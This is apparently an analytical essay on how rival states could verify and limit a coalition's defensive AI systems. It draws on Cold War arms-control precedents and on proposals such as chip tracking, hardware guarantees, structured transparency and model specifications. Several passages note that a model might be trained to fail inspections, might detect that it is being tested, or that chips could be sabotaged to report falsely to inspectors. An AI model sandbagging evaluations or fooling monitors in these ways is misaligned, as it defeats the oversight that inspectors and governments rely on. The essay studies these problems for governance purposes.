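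The American offer favored the United States more than it appeared to, because anyone could already buy good maps of the United States, while secrecy hid the location of Soviet bases and the small number of Soviet long-range bombers. The photographs could have been used to choose targets, and the two sides had no arms agreement for them to verify. Bulganin raised a different objection in a speech on 4 August, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors*. He questioned how effective the measures would be, since both countries were large enough to conceal whatever they liked.

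American U-2 spy planes began crossing the Soviet Union without permission a year later, and their photographs helped show that Washington had overestimated the Soviet bomber force. Soviet openness might therefore have calmed the Americans, but Khrushchev would have lost the benefit of their exaggerated fears. A coalition whose AI is weaker than its rivals believe might refuse inspection for the same reason.

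A Treaty on Open Skies followed in 1992, after the Cold War. It limited the cameras to a resolution at which analysts could tell a tank from a lorry but learn little about the tank, put officers of the host country on each flight, and entitled every member to copies of the pictures. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, after each had accused the other of restricting flights.

### Missiles at the factory gate

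In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. Satellites alone were not enough to police this ban, because the missiles travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night.

The Americans first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but decided they could not accept such inspections themselves after considering what Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the treaty became possible when negotiators found narrower inspections that still revealed enough.

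The hardest site was a factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, which had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had similar-looking first stages. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the factory and measured the vehicles that came out. If a vehicle was large enough to carry a banned missile, they could examine part of its cargo with an X-ray machine, which distinguished the two types without revealing the design of the SS-25. They could also have a few launch canisters opened each year. Soviet inspectors monitored a rocket plant in Utah in a similar way.

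The Soviet Union could still have hidden some missiles elsewhere. American officials considered that risk small enough to accept, so inspectors did not have to prove that the country had no banned missiles. Soviet politicians had also become less worried about letting foreigners in, because they concluded that their generals were mostly protecting waste and incompetence rather than military secrets.

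New leadership may explain why states accept inspection as much as clever procedures do. In a later book, Vaynman argues that states that expect deception sometimes take a calculated risk on intensive verification when domestic change makes a rival's behaviour uncertain. Gorbachev's arrival was such a change. The X-ray machine would have been just as feasible under a Soviet leader who wanted no inspectors, but it would not have been used.

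The treaty provided for inspections only until 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. According to American intelligence, Russia tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some weapons meant for ships or aircraft, and then at short range from a mobile launcher. Each test could pass as legal, but together they showed that Russia had a banned weapon. Russia denied this and in January 2019 displayed the missile's launch tube. American officials stayed away, since nobody can judge a missile's range by looking at its tube, and the United States left the treaty that August.

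AI developers could divide up a forbidden project in the same way. A coalition might test a model's skill at finding flaws at one site and its skill at moving through networks at another. Inspectors who saw only one test would report nothing unusual.

### Visits to two laser sites

In the 1980s the Pentagon described a laser at Sary Shagan, a Soviet missile-defence test site in Kazakhstan, as a possible weapon against American satellites. In July 1989 the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged for scientists and members of Congress to see the laser. *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym* (Cochran, Paine and von Hippel, 1989) records what the visitors saw.

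The visitors found two low-power systems that shared a beam director. One combined 19 ruby lasers of five watts each. The other was a carbon dioxide laser with an output of 20 kilowatts, but only one or two kilowatts reached the beam director. The mirrors had no cooling, and the control computer used 1960s circuits and punch cards. At distances of up to 70 kilometres, the staff had tracked aircraft that carried reflectors, but they had never managed to track a satellite continuously. The visitors concluded that the laser would have to be 1,000 times more powerful to damage a satellite in orbit.

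The Pentagon reviewed the visitors' videotape and announced that its estimate had not changed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ‘Star Wars’ Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says* (1989). Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, objected that the visitors had taken a "snapshot" of one part of a much larger military effort. The Pentagon also had money at stake, since it was citing Soviet anti-satellite capability to justify requesting $94.5 million for similar American weapons.

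The visitors had much the better case about the laser itself, because a laser that lacks power and cooling can't burn through a satellite whatever its owner intends, but Gaffney was right about the rest of the country. Near the laser, Cochran and colleagues saw an empty underground room about 70 metres long, with blast doors. Their hosts said it was built around 1970 for a powerful laser driven by chemical explosions, and that the project had ended at an early stage. The visitors could confirm that the room was empty, but they couldn't rule out that the work had continued elsewhere.

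Von Hippel later compared ways to check for anti-satellite lasers. Monitoring stations that detect scattered light would cost millions of dollars, while sending inspectors to look inside suspicious buildings would cost about $10,000 in air tickets. He preferred the visits, if governments would allow them. Visits work best for buildings that look suspicious from outside, and a laser weapon could make a building look suspicious because it needs a large beam director with a view of the sky.

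In December 1989, ten Soviet scientists and negotiators toured Alpha, a chemical laser in California that the Pentagon hoped to develop into an orbital weapon. They spent about three hours examining the equipment and climbed inside its vacuum chamber, but did not see the laser fire, according to *Soviets Visit TRW Lab for Precedent-Setting Briefing on SDI Work* (Los Angeles Times, 1989). American officials hoped the tour would win support for regular laboratory visits under a treaty on space defences, but the treaty was never concluded. In 1991, an American official said the tour was meant to show that "there were no surprises" (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

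A visitor to one of the coalition's data centres would learn less than the visitors to Sary Shagan did. The visitor could estimate the building's computing capacity from its power supply, but couldn't tell whether the chips were repairing hospital software or searching for ways into a foreign army's network.

### Biodefence

Research on defences against disease resembles the coalition's patching service more closely than lasers or missiles do. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but allows work on dangerous pathogens for protective purposes. Vaccine researchers may need to grow a pathogen, study how it spreads through the air, and learn how it might resist existing drugs, all of which a weapons laboratory would also do.

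The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its members agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly declarations about laboratories and disease outbreaks, and in 1991 they agreed to declare their biodefence programmes too. Many members sent nothing, and no one was responsible for checking the declarations that others sent. Other governments also had reason to doubt Moscow's declarations after what *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* calls the large-scale Soviet violation of the convention.

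In September 1992, the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological sites. Visitors saw several civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, but the three governments could not agree on terms for military ones, and the process died out. The visits did little to settle the argument about what the sites were for. Russian visitors went to a plant in Indiana that the American army had built during the Second World War to fill anthrax bombs, and that Pfizer had since used to make antibiotics. An observer could see its old fermenters as left over from an old weapons programme or as kept in reserve for a new one.

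Defensive research can alarm outsiders even when those doing it are sincere. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb, assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment, and planned to produce anthrax that might resist vaccines. Officials said they needed to understand the threat. The United States had left these projects out of its declarations, and it would surely have suspected any rival that did the same.

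Biological inspectors can at least check the scale of production, since a vaccine laboratory has little use for tonnes of anthrax. Scale is a poor guide for software, because the coalition could use its patching service for attacks without any extra equipment.

### What an inspector would have to establish

The rival's inspectors would have to establish that the coalition's known systems lack threatening capabilities or tendencies, and that the coalition has no hidden systems. Visitors to Sary Shagan assessed one laser's capabilities well but could not rule out hidden systems.

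*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why some technologies are easier to inspect than others. Inspectors need less access if they can easily distinguish military from civilian uses. They also learn fewer secrets if the owner has not built the technology into its armed forces and economy. Katzke and Futerman use this argument to claim that states could police a ban on superintelligence, because a project to build it would stand out from ordinary AI and nothing important would depend on it yet. They suggest keeping the computers used to train it away from those that run military AI. They also think a ban could work even if verification were far from perfect, because each side would prefer a world in which neither built superintelligence.

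The coalition's system is much harder to inspect. Its patching service uses skills that are also useful to attackers, and it works inside banks and hospitals whose secrets deserve protection. The coalition also intends to keep the system, so the rival can't take comfort in both sides going without one. The coalition could make inspection easier by running the disabling service on separate computers in separate buildings. Inspectors could then examine that service, the most frightening part of the system, without seeing patients' records or a bank's code.

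### Examining known systems

A rival could ask to test the coalition's models on premises that both sides control. The inspectors would first record a fingerprint of the model, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. They would test whether the model could break into practice networks, then check that the copies in daily use had the same fingerprint. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose running these tests in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides sensitive data from both. They warn that current chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded state, and that the science of testing models is at an early stage.

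It is easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't. A model may fail a test because the inspectors prompted it badly or lacked the right tools, or because its owner trained it to fail. The owner could also restore a missing skill with a little extra training after the inspectors left, so they would need to check repeatedly that the model's fingerprint hadn't changed.

The disabling service must be able to enter guarded computers to do its job, so inspectors would have to test how it tends to use that ability. They might stage 3,000 cases in which a rogue agent hides in a foreign army's network, and see whether the service stops at the border and asks for permission. If it stops and asks every time, they can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail to do so in fewer than about one case in 1,000. This holds only if real cases resemble the staged ones, the service can't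 detect that it is being tested, and no later government changes its instructions (the type shift problem again).

Inspectors may also want to know what the chips are doing between tests. Scher and Thiergart describe one method in which the coalition records all the work its chips do, and inspectors rerun a random sample of that work to check whether the results match. This requires a data centre that both sides trust with the coalition's secrets, which would be hard to build. Inspectors could instead try to infer the work from the chips' power consumption, but a deceptive state could disguise the work.

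A simpler method is to restrict the flow of data between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast connections to one another but only a slow link to the outside, which could carry a model's written answers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. This would make secret training harder, but the patching service could still do harm, because instructions for breaking into a network are also short enough to send over the slow link.

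### Looking for hidden systems

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because shipyards were visible and construction took years. They failed to limit air forces, partly because a factory for civilian aircraft could switch to making bombers. Large data centres are also easy to see, and satellite photographs of them reveal little that rivals could not already learn. But a government can spread its chips across many small buildings and connect them.

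Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips there. They could then visit the declared data centres, count the chips again and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Chips could also prove their location by answering signals from servers in known places. A chip that answers within five milliseconds can't be more than 750 kilometres from the server, because the signal can't travel faster than light. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers, because another machine could then answer in its place.

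Even a complete count of the coalition's chips does not show how the coalition uses them. A million chips provide 8.76 billion chip-hours a year. A secret training run on 20,000 chips for 100 days would use 48 million chip-hours, or about 0.55 per cent of that total. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for about 99.5 per cent of the coalition's computing, and an even larger share once better algorithms made the run need less computing.

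The records are reliable only if the chips report accurately. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses chips with an added processor that can verify claims about what the chip computes. A state might sabotage that processor during manufacture so that it gives inspectors false reports. To guard against this, the paper proposes rigorous tests on a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000.

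If a state has slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production and one chip in 1,000 is sampled at random, each compromised chip has a 0.999 chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all of them are left out is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 63 per cent. In general, with a sampling rate p and n compromised chips, the chance of sampling at least one is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

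This figure assumes that the state can't influence which chips the inspectors choose, and that the test never misses a compromised chip. If the test detects only half of the compromised chips it examines, the chance falls to 39 per cent. The chance also depends heavily on how many compromised chips the state needs. With only ten, the chance of catching one is about 1 per cent, and Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model. Testing three chips in every 1,000 would raise the chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised chips to 95 per cent. Testing more chips doesn't help detect those made in a secret factory, because they never enter the sample.

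False alarms also matter. If inspectors test 1,000 chips from a production run of a million, and the test wrongly flags one good chip in 1,000, they have a 63 per cent chance of finding false evidence against an innocent state. They would need a second, independent test before accusing anyone.

Interviews and spying can reveal systems that don't appear in any records. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. Governments can't count on such defections, but they can interview engineers in private and protect those who report violations. Scher and Thiergart expect both methods to work for many kinds of claim. The engineers would need somewhere safe to go, and the coalition would worry that interviewers were recruiting spies.

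These methods can reinforce one another. If satellites, chip records and informants have independent chances of 50, 50 and 30 per cent of exposing a secret project, the project has an 18 per cent chance of escaping all three. In practice, a state that is good at deceiving satellites is probably also good at keeping its engineers quiet, so the real chance of escape would be higher.

### Structured transparency

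The X-ray machine at Votkinsk let inspectors answer one question while keeping other information hidden. *Structured transparency* applies this idea to information in general. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) defines it as enforcing a prior decision about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is inside.

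They divide the task into five parts, which they explain by comparison with sending a letter. The coalition could apply all five to the secret list of software flaws that its patching service has found but not yet repaired. The rival wants to know that the coalition is not saving flaws for an attack, but seeing the list would let the rival mount its own.

| Part | In a letter | In an inspection of the flaw list |
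|---|---|---|
| **Input privacy** | The envelope | An agreed program reads the list, but no inspector does |
| **Output privacy** | Leaving sensitive details out | The program reports only whether the coalition has kept any flaw for more than 90 days |
| **Input verification** | The signature | Each entry matches a fingerprint that the coalition published on finding the flaw |
| **Output verification** | The wax seal | Both sides can confirm that the agreed program produced the answer |
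| **Flow governance** | A safe that only the recipient can open | Neither side can change the program or its questions alone |

If the rival could ask about one piece of software after another, it could gradually reconstruct the list from the yes-or-no answers. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance on a few questions about the list as a whole.

Existing cryptography can do such calculations in principle, though some methods are slow. These calculations would ease what Trask and colleagues call the *bundling problem*, having to reveal a lot of irrelevant information to prove one fact, as when somebody shows a whole driving licence to prove their age. They would also reduce the need to trust an overseer who sees everything and might misuse it. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) notes that small organisations could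 audit information they cannot access themselves. A poor or neutral country could then take part without guarding the coalition's secrets.

*Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) extends the idea to assurances between states about their military capabilities. Some secrecy can make both sides safer, since neither can destroy forces it can't find. The coalition might therefore prove that its defences obey agreed limits without revealing their location.

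But cryptography can't make an owner put a secret into the system. If the coalition leaves a flaw off the list, the program will correctly report that the list is clean. Structured transparency makes it much safer to inspect systems the coalition has declared, but finding hidden ones still depends on chip counts, informants and spies.

### Who should inspect?

Past inspections suggest that the inspectors whom a rival trusts most are also the ones whom the inspected state most fears.

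| Inspectors | Main advantage | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The rival's officials** | Their own government believes them | They may collect secrets for an attack | Americans at Votkinsk |
| **An international body** | It can report a verdict without passing on the details | Member states may plant spies in it | UN inspectors in Iraq |
| **Private foreign experts** | They can go where officials can't yet agree to go | Their government can ignore them | Visitors to Sary Shagan |
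| **Domestic auditors** | They can see the most with the least danger | The rival may think they are loyal to their own state | American AI evaluators |

A clean report reassures a rival less when the rival distrusts the inspector. In the earlier example, the rival put the chance that the coalition was aggressive at 0.3 and would fight if that chance was above 0.2. If every aggressive coalition has a hidden attack system, and the rival's own inspectors would find it 80 per cent of the time, then finding nothing lowers the chance of aggression to about 0.08, and the rival waits. Domestic auditors might be just as skilful, but if the rival expects them to conceal half of what they find, their clean report lowers the chance only to about 0.205, so the rival still fights, even if the auditors told the truth.

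A mixed team could combine some of these strengths. The rival's experts would design the tests, an international body would run them, and the coalition's staff would watch for attempts to copy secrets. The rival would receive only the result. Neutral staff would be hard to find, because most people who know how to test the strongest models have worked for American or Chinese organisations. For physical sites, the coalition could also allow the rival a fixed number of short-notice inspections each year, as the Stockholm rules did for troops.

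### The evaluators and auditors promised in 2026

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to accepting them, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported.

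Evaluators who work inside a company could learn far more than occasional visitors. They could watch a model develop, talk to its engineers and notice if a large block of computing time disappeared from the records. If they could publish what they found, a foreign government would get a better picture of American AI than it has now.

An inspection's findings might not reassure a rival. An honest report that a model is excellent at breaking into networks would confirm what the rival feared. Safety evaluators also tend to test whether a model might escape human control. A model that obeys every order would pass, but its perfect obedience to the American government could make it more dangerous to a rival.

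The pledges also cover only the companies, so evaluators and auditors would not see a government further train a delivered model for military use on a classified network. If a company chooses its own evaluators, a suspicious foreign government has an easy reason to dismiss their findings.

A foreign government could learn more from the pledges if the companies let experts from several countries take part, and if the American government gave evaluators access to its own versions of the models. It could start with versions meant for defence, such as those that patch software. The evaluators should also be free to announce at once that they have lost access to a project, even if they can't say why, because a government about to use a defensive system for attack would probably remove them first.

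## Hard limits on what the system can do

An honest inspection can confirm a rival's fears, so the coalition may also need *hard limits*, which are restrictions on the system that the coalition's own leaders can't lift quickly or in secret.

| What the limit restricts | Example in the coalition's system | Doubt it mainly answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability**: what the system is able to do | The DNA-screening model has no tools for designing sequences | What it can do now | The owner may add the skill later |
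| **Scope**: where it can act | The disabling service works only on members' computers | What it can do now | The owner may move the boundary |
| **Quantity**: how much of it exists | The patching service runs on a fixed number of chips | How fast its owner could convert it | Better algorithms do more with the same chips |
| **Permitted use**: when and why the owner may use it | Operators may disable an agent only with the consent of the machine's owner | What a stronger owner will want | A later government may change the rule |

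Limits on capability, scope and quantity constrain the AI systems themselves, so rivals learn little from them about what the owner will want once it is stronger. A rule about permitted use addresses that uncertainty, but it restrains a stronger owner only if someone else can enforce it or if repealing it takes long enough for others to react.

### A treaty that limited defences

The main precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Each country agreed to leave almost all of its territory undefended against the other's nuclear missiles. A country that can't block retaliation has little reason to strike first, and its rival has less reason to build extra missiles to get past missile defenses.

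Each side could defend two areas, its capital and one field of long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The official summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* explains that the areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not grow into a regional defence. In 1974 the two countries cut the limit to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, while the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and shut down the defences there in 1976.

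The limit on scope mattered as much as the limit on quantity. Suppose an American first strike had left the Soviet Union with only 100 warheads. A hundred perfect interceptors covering the whole United States could have stopped them all. But interceptors around one missile field could not have protected New York or Chicago, so the Soviet Union could still have retaliated.

Each side also had to worry about *breakout*, the rapid conversion of a permitted defence into a prohibited one. Factories could make interceptors fairly quickly, but the large radars that guided them took years to build, so the negotiators wrote especially detailed rules for radars. The State Department (1972) explained that the treaty banned even a "base" for a national defence, including radars built for other purposes that could support one. With a few exceptions, neither side could deploy a modern radar if its average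 power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres exceeded three million. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outward, so that they would be of little use for defending the interior.

The treaty also banned missile defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, which would have been harder to count and could have covered more territory. Neither side could build launchers that reloaded rapidly or upgrade its anti-aircraft missiles to stop long-range ones. Under these rules, a side that decided to cheat would have needed longer to build a working national missile defence, and the other side could use satellites to look for early signs.

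The treaty therefore answered the first two doubts much better than the third. Neither country built a nationwide shield while the treaty lasted, but the arms race continued, and both added thousands of nuclear warheads in its first fifteen years.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Moscow claimed it was for tracking objects in space. American hardliners saw it as evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight a nuclear war, and prominent supporters of arms control agreed that it broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

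The real motive for the radar's location seems to have been convenience. In *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), the arms-control scholar Michael Krepon drew on a book by two former Soviet experts, who recalled that the Soviet Union needed an early-warning radar to cover the north-east. Builders at a lawful site such as Norilsk would have faced harsh weather and little infrastructure, so the defence minister and the General Staff chose a cheaper site inland. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* reported that American intelligence analysts disagreed about how well the radar would suit a missile defence. An attacker could easily destroy a fixed radar, and any missile defence that relied on it would then fail.

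Soviet officials knew about the problem well before they admitted it. Katayev (1986), an arms adviser to the Communist Party leadership, conceded in an internal note that the radar's antenna faced the wrong way. Eleven months later, in *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues (1987) still hoped to trade the radar for concessions on American radars in Greenland and England, which Moscow considered illegal. As a last resort, they suggested dismantling the radar's equipment if both countries gave up, for ten years, their right to leave the treaty.

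The United States would not bargain, and in 1988 it declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviet Union levelled the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, admitted the violation to his parliament in October 1989. He said the leadership had taken some time to learn the whole truth, although he had signed the 1987 memorandum himself.

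The coalition could commit a similar violation for similar reasons. Its engineers might install the disabling service in a foreign data centre because the electricity there was cheap, and a rival would take this as preparation for an attack. With a clear limit, a rival can detect a breach without knowing the motive, but even a careless breach will look hostile. The coalition should therefore choose limits that its engineers can realistically obey, and give a civilian office the power to stop any project that crosses them.

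### Weapons that the treaty did not name

The treaty's negotiators foresaw that lasers or other devices might replace interceptors. In an agreed statement, the two sides promised to discuss limits on defences "based on other physical principles" if anyone created them. In October 1985 Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, implied on television that this statement allowed the United States to develop and test such weapons, which the Strategic Defense Initiative would need to do. The next day Nitze, in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, reminded him that the government had been telling Congress and American allies that the ban on mobile and space-based systems covered the new technologies too.

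Supporters of McFarlane's broad reading argued in *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987) that the agreed statement would be unnecessary if the treaty's main rules already covered future technologies. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* reported that Senator Sam Nunn relied heavily on what officials had told the Senate in 1972 to defend the narrow reading. Nunn had the better case because the treaty defined a missile defence by its function, countering strategic missiles in flight, and said only that such systems "currently" consisted of interceptors, launchers and radars. The agreed statement still had a purpose on his reading because it covered new kinds of fixed, land-based defence, which a country could test but not deploy. Both governments had also followed the narrow reading for years.

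Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty, came to think this dispute missed the central problem. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a discussion he had, about 15 years after the treaty, with John Rhinelander, who had also worked on the negotiations. Rhinelander said the real issue was what counted as a component. Nitze had discussed measurable thresholds for lasers and particle beams with a Soviet scientist, similar to the formula for radars.

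An AI agreement will need to define the systems it restricts by what they do, and to set measurable thresholds. If it restricts "language models trained for hacking", a developer may build something equally dangerous that isn't a language model. A restriction on any system that enters computers without their owners' permission would last longer, but governments would still have to agree on how well a system must do this before the restriction applies.

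### From the American withdrawal to Golden Dome

The ABM Treaty had no end date, but either side could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001. The United States argued that hostile states and other groups were seeking long-range missiles and weapons of mass destruction, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Bush promised that withdrawal would not undermine Russian security and repeated a pledge to reduce deployed American strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200.

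Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, called the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, because Russia could penetrate missile defences. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and within days builders broke ground in Alaska on a site that the treaty had banned, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Russia then abandoned the START II nuclear arms treaty. In 2018 Putin unveiled several weapons meant to evade American defences and said that Russia had developed them because of the withdrawal. Russia prepared for a larger American shield even though the small one did not worry it much.

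The coalition faces the same pressure from third parties that Bush described. If it promises a rival to limit its defences, it must still be able to stop terrorists and rogue agents, or it will probably abandon the promise. It would also need to give longer notice relative to the speed of the technology. Six months was a short time when a radar took years to build, but AI developers could train and deploy a new model in that time.

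Golden Dome, the American missile-defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025, shows what a defence can look like without agreed limits. The ABM Treaty confined defences to small areas and banned them in space. Golden Dome is supposed to cover the whole country and include interceptors in orbit. The order named attacks by peer adversaries, in practice Russia and China, among the threats, and Washington has not agreed a ceiling on interceptors with either country. Interceptors that hit missiles just after launch must also pass over rivals' territory, and they might be able to destroy satellites.

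In May 2025 Russia and China jointly called Golden Dome, America's planned missile shield, deeply destabilising, and said it disregarded the link between offensive and defensive weapons. China's foreign ministry said the plan had strong offensive implications and urged Washington to drop it. The Kremlin's spokesman initially took a softer line, calling the shield a sovereign American matter but saying it made new talks on strategic stability necessary. Neither country's nuclear programme is purely a response to Golden Dome, and China was expanding its arsenal well before the announcement. Many physicists also doubt that the shield could stop a large attack. But a rival has to plan for the shield America might have in twenty years, and without a hard limit on what that shield can do, the rival can assume almost any capability.

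### Active shields

The coalition could try to build a limit on their use into its weapons. An active shield, which Drexler proposed in 1987, would examine evidence about its surroundings and unlock only if that evidence showed an attack by the other side. The electronic locks that stop officers from firing nuclear weapons without authorisation are a partial precedent. Patell and Guest point out that these locks restrain individuals, whereas an active shield has to restrain the state that owns it.

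To be reassured, a rival would need proof that an active shield's design prevents its use in a first strike, that its owner can't remove the lock, and that no factory is making unlocked replacements. Active shields would also have to make up a large share of the owner's arsenal. Suppose the coalition has 1,000 weapons and needs 700 for a successful first strike. If 400 are active shields, the other 600 are too few. But if better AI reduces the number needed to 500, those 600 are enough.

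The shields would also have to resist deception, whether a rival hides a real attack or the coalition fakes an attack on itself to unlock them. Patell and Guest add that the potential for deception could spoil the negotiations, because each side would favour conditions it secretly knew how to fake.

*Coercive Cooperation* is more optimistic. It predicts that advanced AI will make it possible to deploy precisely constrained weapons on a massive scale, and argues that arms makers could redirect much of their existing work towards them. This might eventually solve the problem of what the arsenal contains, but during the transition the coalition would have both new defenses and old weapons. A rival might fear that combination more than the old weapons alone, since the defenses could protect the coalition from retaliation.

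*Geofencing*, which stops a weapon from working outside a permitted area, is an easier case because it depends only on the weapon's location, not on who started a war. Patell and Guest imagine an American long-range missile that disables itself on entering an adversary's airspace. Such a missile could not be used to strike the adversary's territory, even in retaliation, so geofencing suits defensive drones and interceptors better than a nuclear deterrent.

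Software is harder to geofence, because computers can disguise their location. But the coalition could encrypt its disabling tool so that each copy works only with a secret key held by the owner of the network it enters. The tool would only have to check whether the owner had let it in, not whether the coalition was under attack. The coalition would still have to prove that it had not kept an unlocked copy.

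### Guarantees built into chips

*Hardware-enabled guarantees*, the tamper-resistant chip mechanisms that could report to inspectors, could also enforce limits. In the stricter version that Aarne and Petrie describe, a chip will not run any job that breaks an agreed set of rules. The chip accepts new rules only if all, or a large majority, of the participating states digitally sign them, so no government can lift a limit alone.

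States could use such chips to support two kinds of promise. A *balance-of-power guarantee* prevents any state from getting too far ahead in AI. The chips might cap the size of training runs, or each side might hold a licence that the other's chips need to keep working. A *sovereignty guarantee* lets the leading state pull ahead but forbids it to threaten other states' survival. The leading state might promise not to develop technology that defeats their nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons.

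The leading state prefers a sovereignty guarantee because the guarantee lets it keep most of the benefits of its lead. Lagging states prefer a balance of power because they may never again be as well placed to demand one. Suppose the coalition's overall strength is 100 and grows by 40 per cent a year, while the rival's is 50 and grows by 20 per cent. After five years the coalition has about 538 and the rival about 124, so a lead of two to one has become more than four to one. If someone then invents a weapon that the sovereignty guarantee does not cover, the rival has much less power to insist on a new limit.

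A balance-of-power guarantee that caps computing power leaves each side free to improve its algorithms, and AI may speed up that work. The states would also have to agree on an acceptable balance, which might be harder than designing the chips. The coalition and its rival might settle on a mixture, such as a sovereignty guarantee plus a maximum ratio between their total computing capacities.

Rules that chips enforce can be less safe than rules that states only check. If the coalition secretly found a way to unlock its own chips, the rival's chips would stay locked while the coalition pulled ahead. Aarne and Petrie therefore think agreements based on verification would probably be more stable, since a state that detects cheating can respond immediately. Enforced rules are better only if a very brief violation could be decisive.

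Aarne and Petrie's simple model suggests that either kind of agreement could last. Suppose a state values winning the AI race at 1.5 times the existing balance of power, and would have a 75 per cent chance of winning if it cheated first. Ignoring the danger of catastrophe, cheating is worth 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. They calculate that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in the race could be enough to make cheating a bad choice. The result depends heavily on how much governments value victory, and a government that feared subordination might value it far more.

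A more basic limitation is that the chips can check a computation but not what someone does with the result, which is often what makes it dangerous. Aarne and Petrie note that a chip would have difficulty detecting whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying packages or bombs. The technology may also take several years to develop.

### Rules for models and for governments

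A *model specification* sets out how a developer wants an AI model to behave. Developers then train the model to follow it, for example by adjusting the model towards answers that human raters prefer. Patell and Guest suggest that American developers could write respect for other states' sovereignty into their specifications. The United States has already pledged such respect in the United Nations Charter and elsewhere, so the rule would extend an existing commitment to American AI models.

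The coalition's specification might forbid a model from entering or disabling a computer in another country without that country's consent. The rule would need careful wording, because a rival's army might rent a server inside the coalition, and a patching model has to break into test machines to do its job. The rule would have to be narrow enough to allow legitimate repairs, but if it has too many exceptions, an operator can present an attack as one of them.

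Even an imperfect rule could signal defensive intent. Patell and Guest propose public procedures for changing the rule, audits whenever someone removes it, and strict limits on who can use an unrestricted model. These measures would slow an aggressive government down and make it more likely to be exposed. But a rival learns little from seeing a government train models to follow instructions, because every developer and government wants obedient models anyway.

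Domestic law can restrain the people who give the orders. In the United States, only Congress can formally declare war, but presidents have often used limited force without asking. The War Powers Resolution requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless Congress agrees. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities" and that the deadline therefore did not apply.

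AI might widen such gaps. Patell and Guest examine a 2014 bill that would have required consultation before a significant armed conflict. It covered combat operations involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. An automated strike might involve no soldiers and finish in an hour, so a new law would need to define a first strike by its effects on the target.

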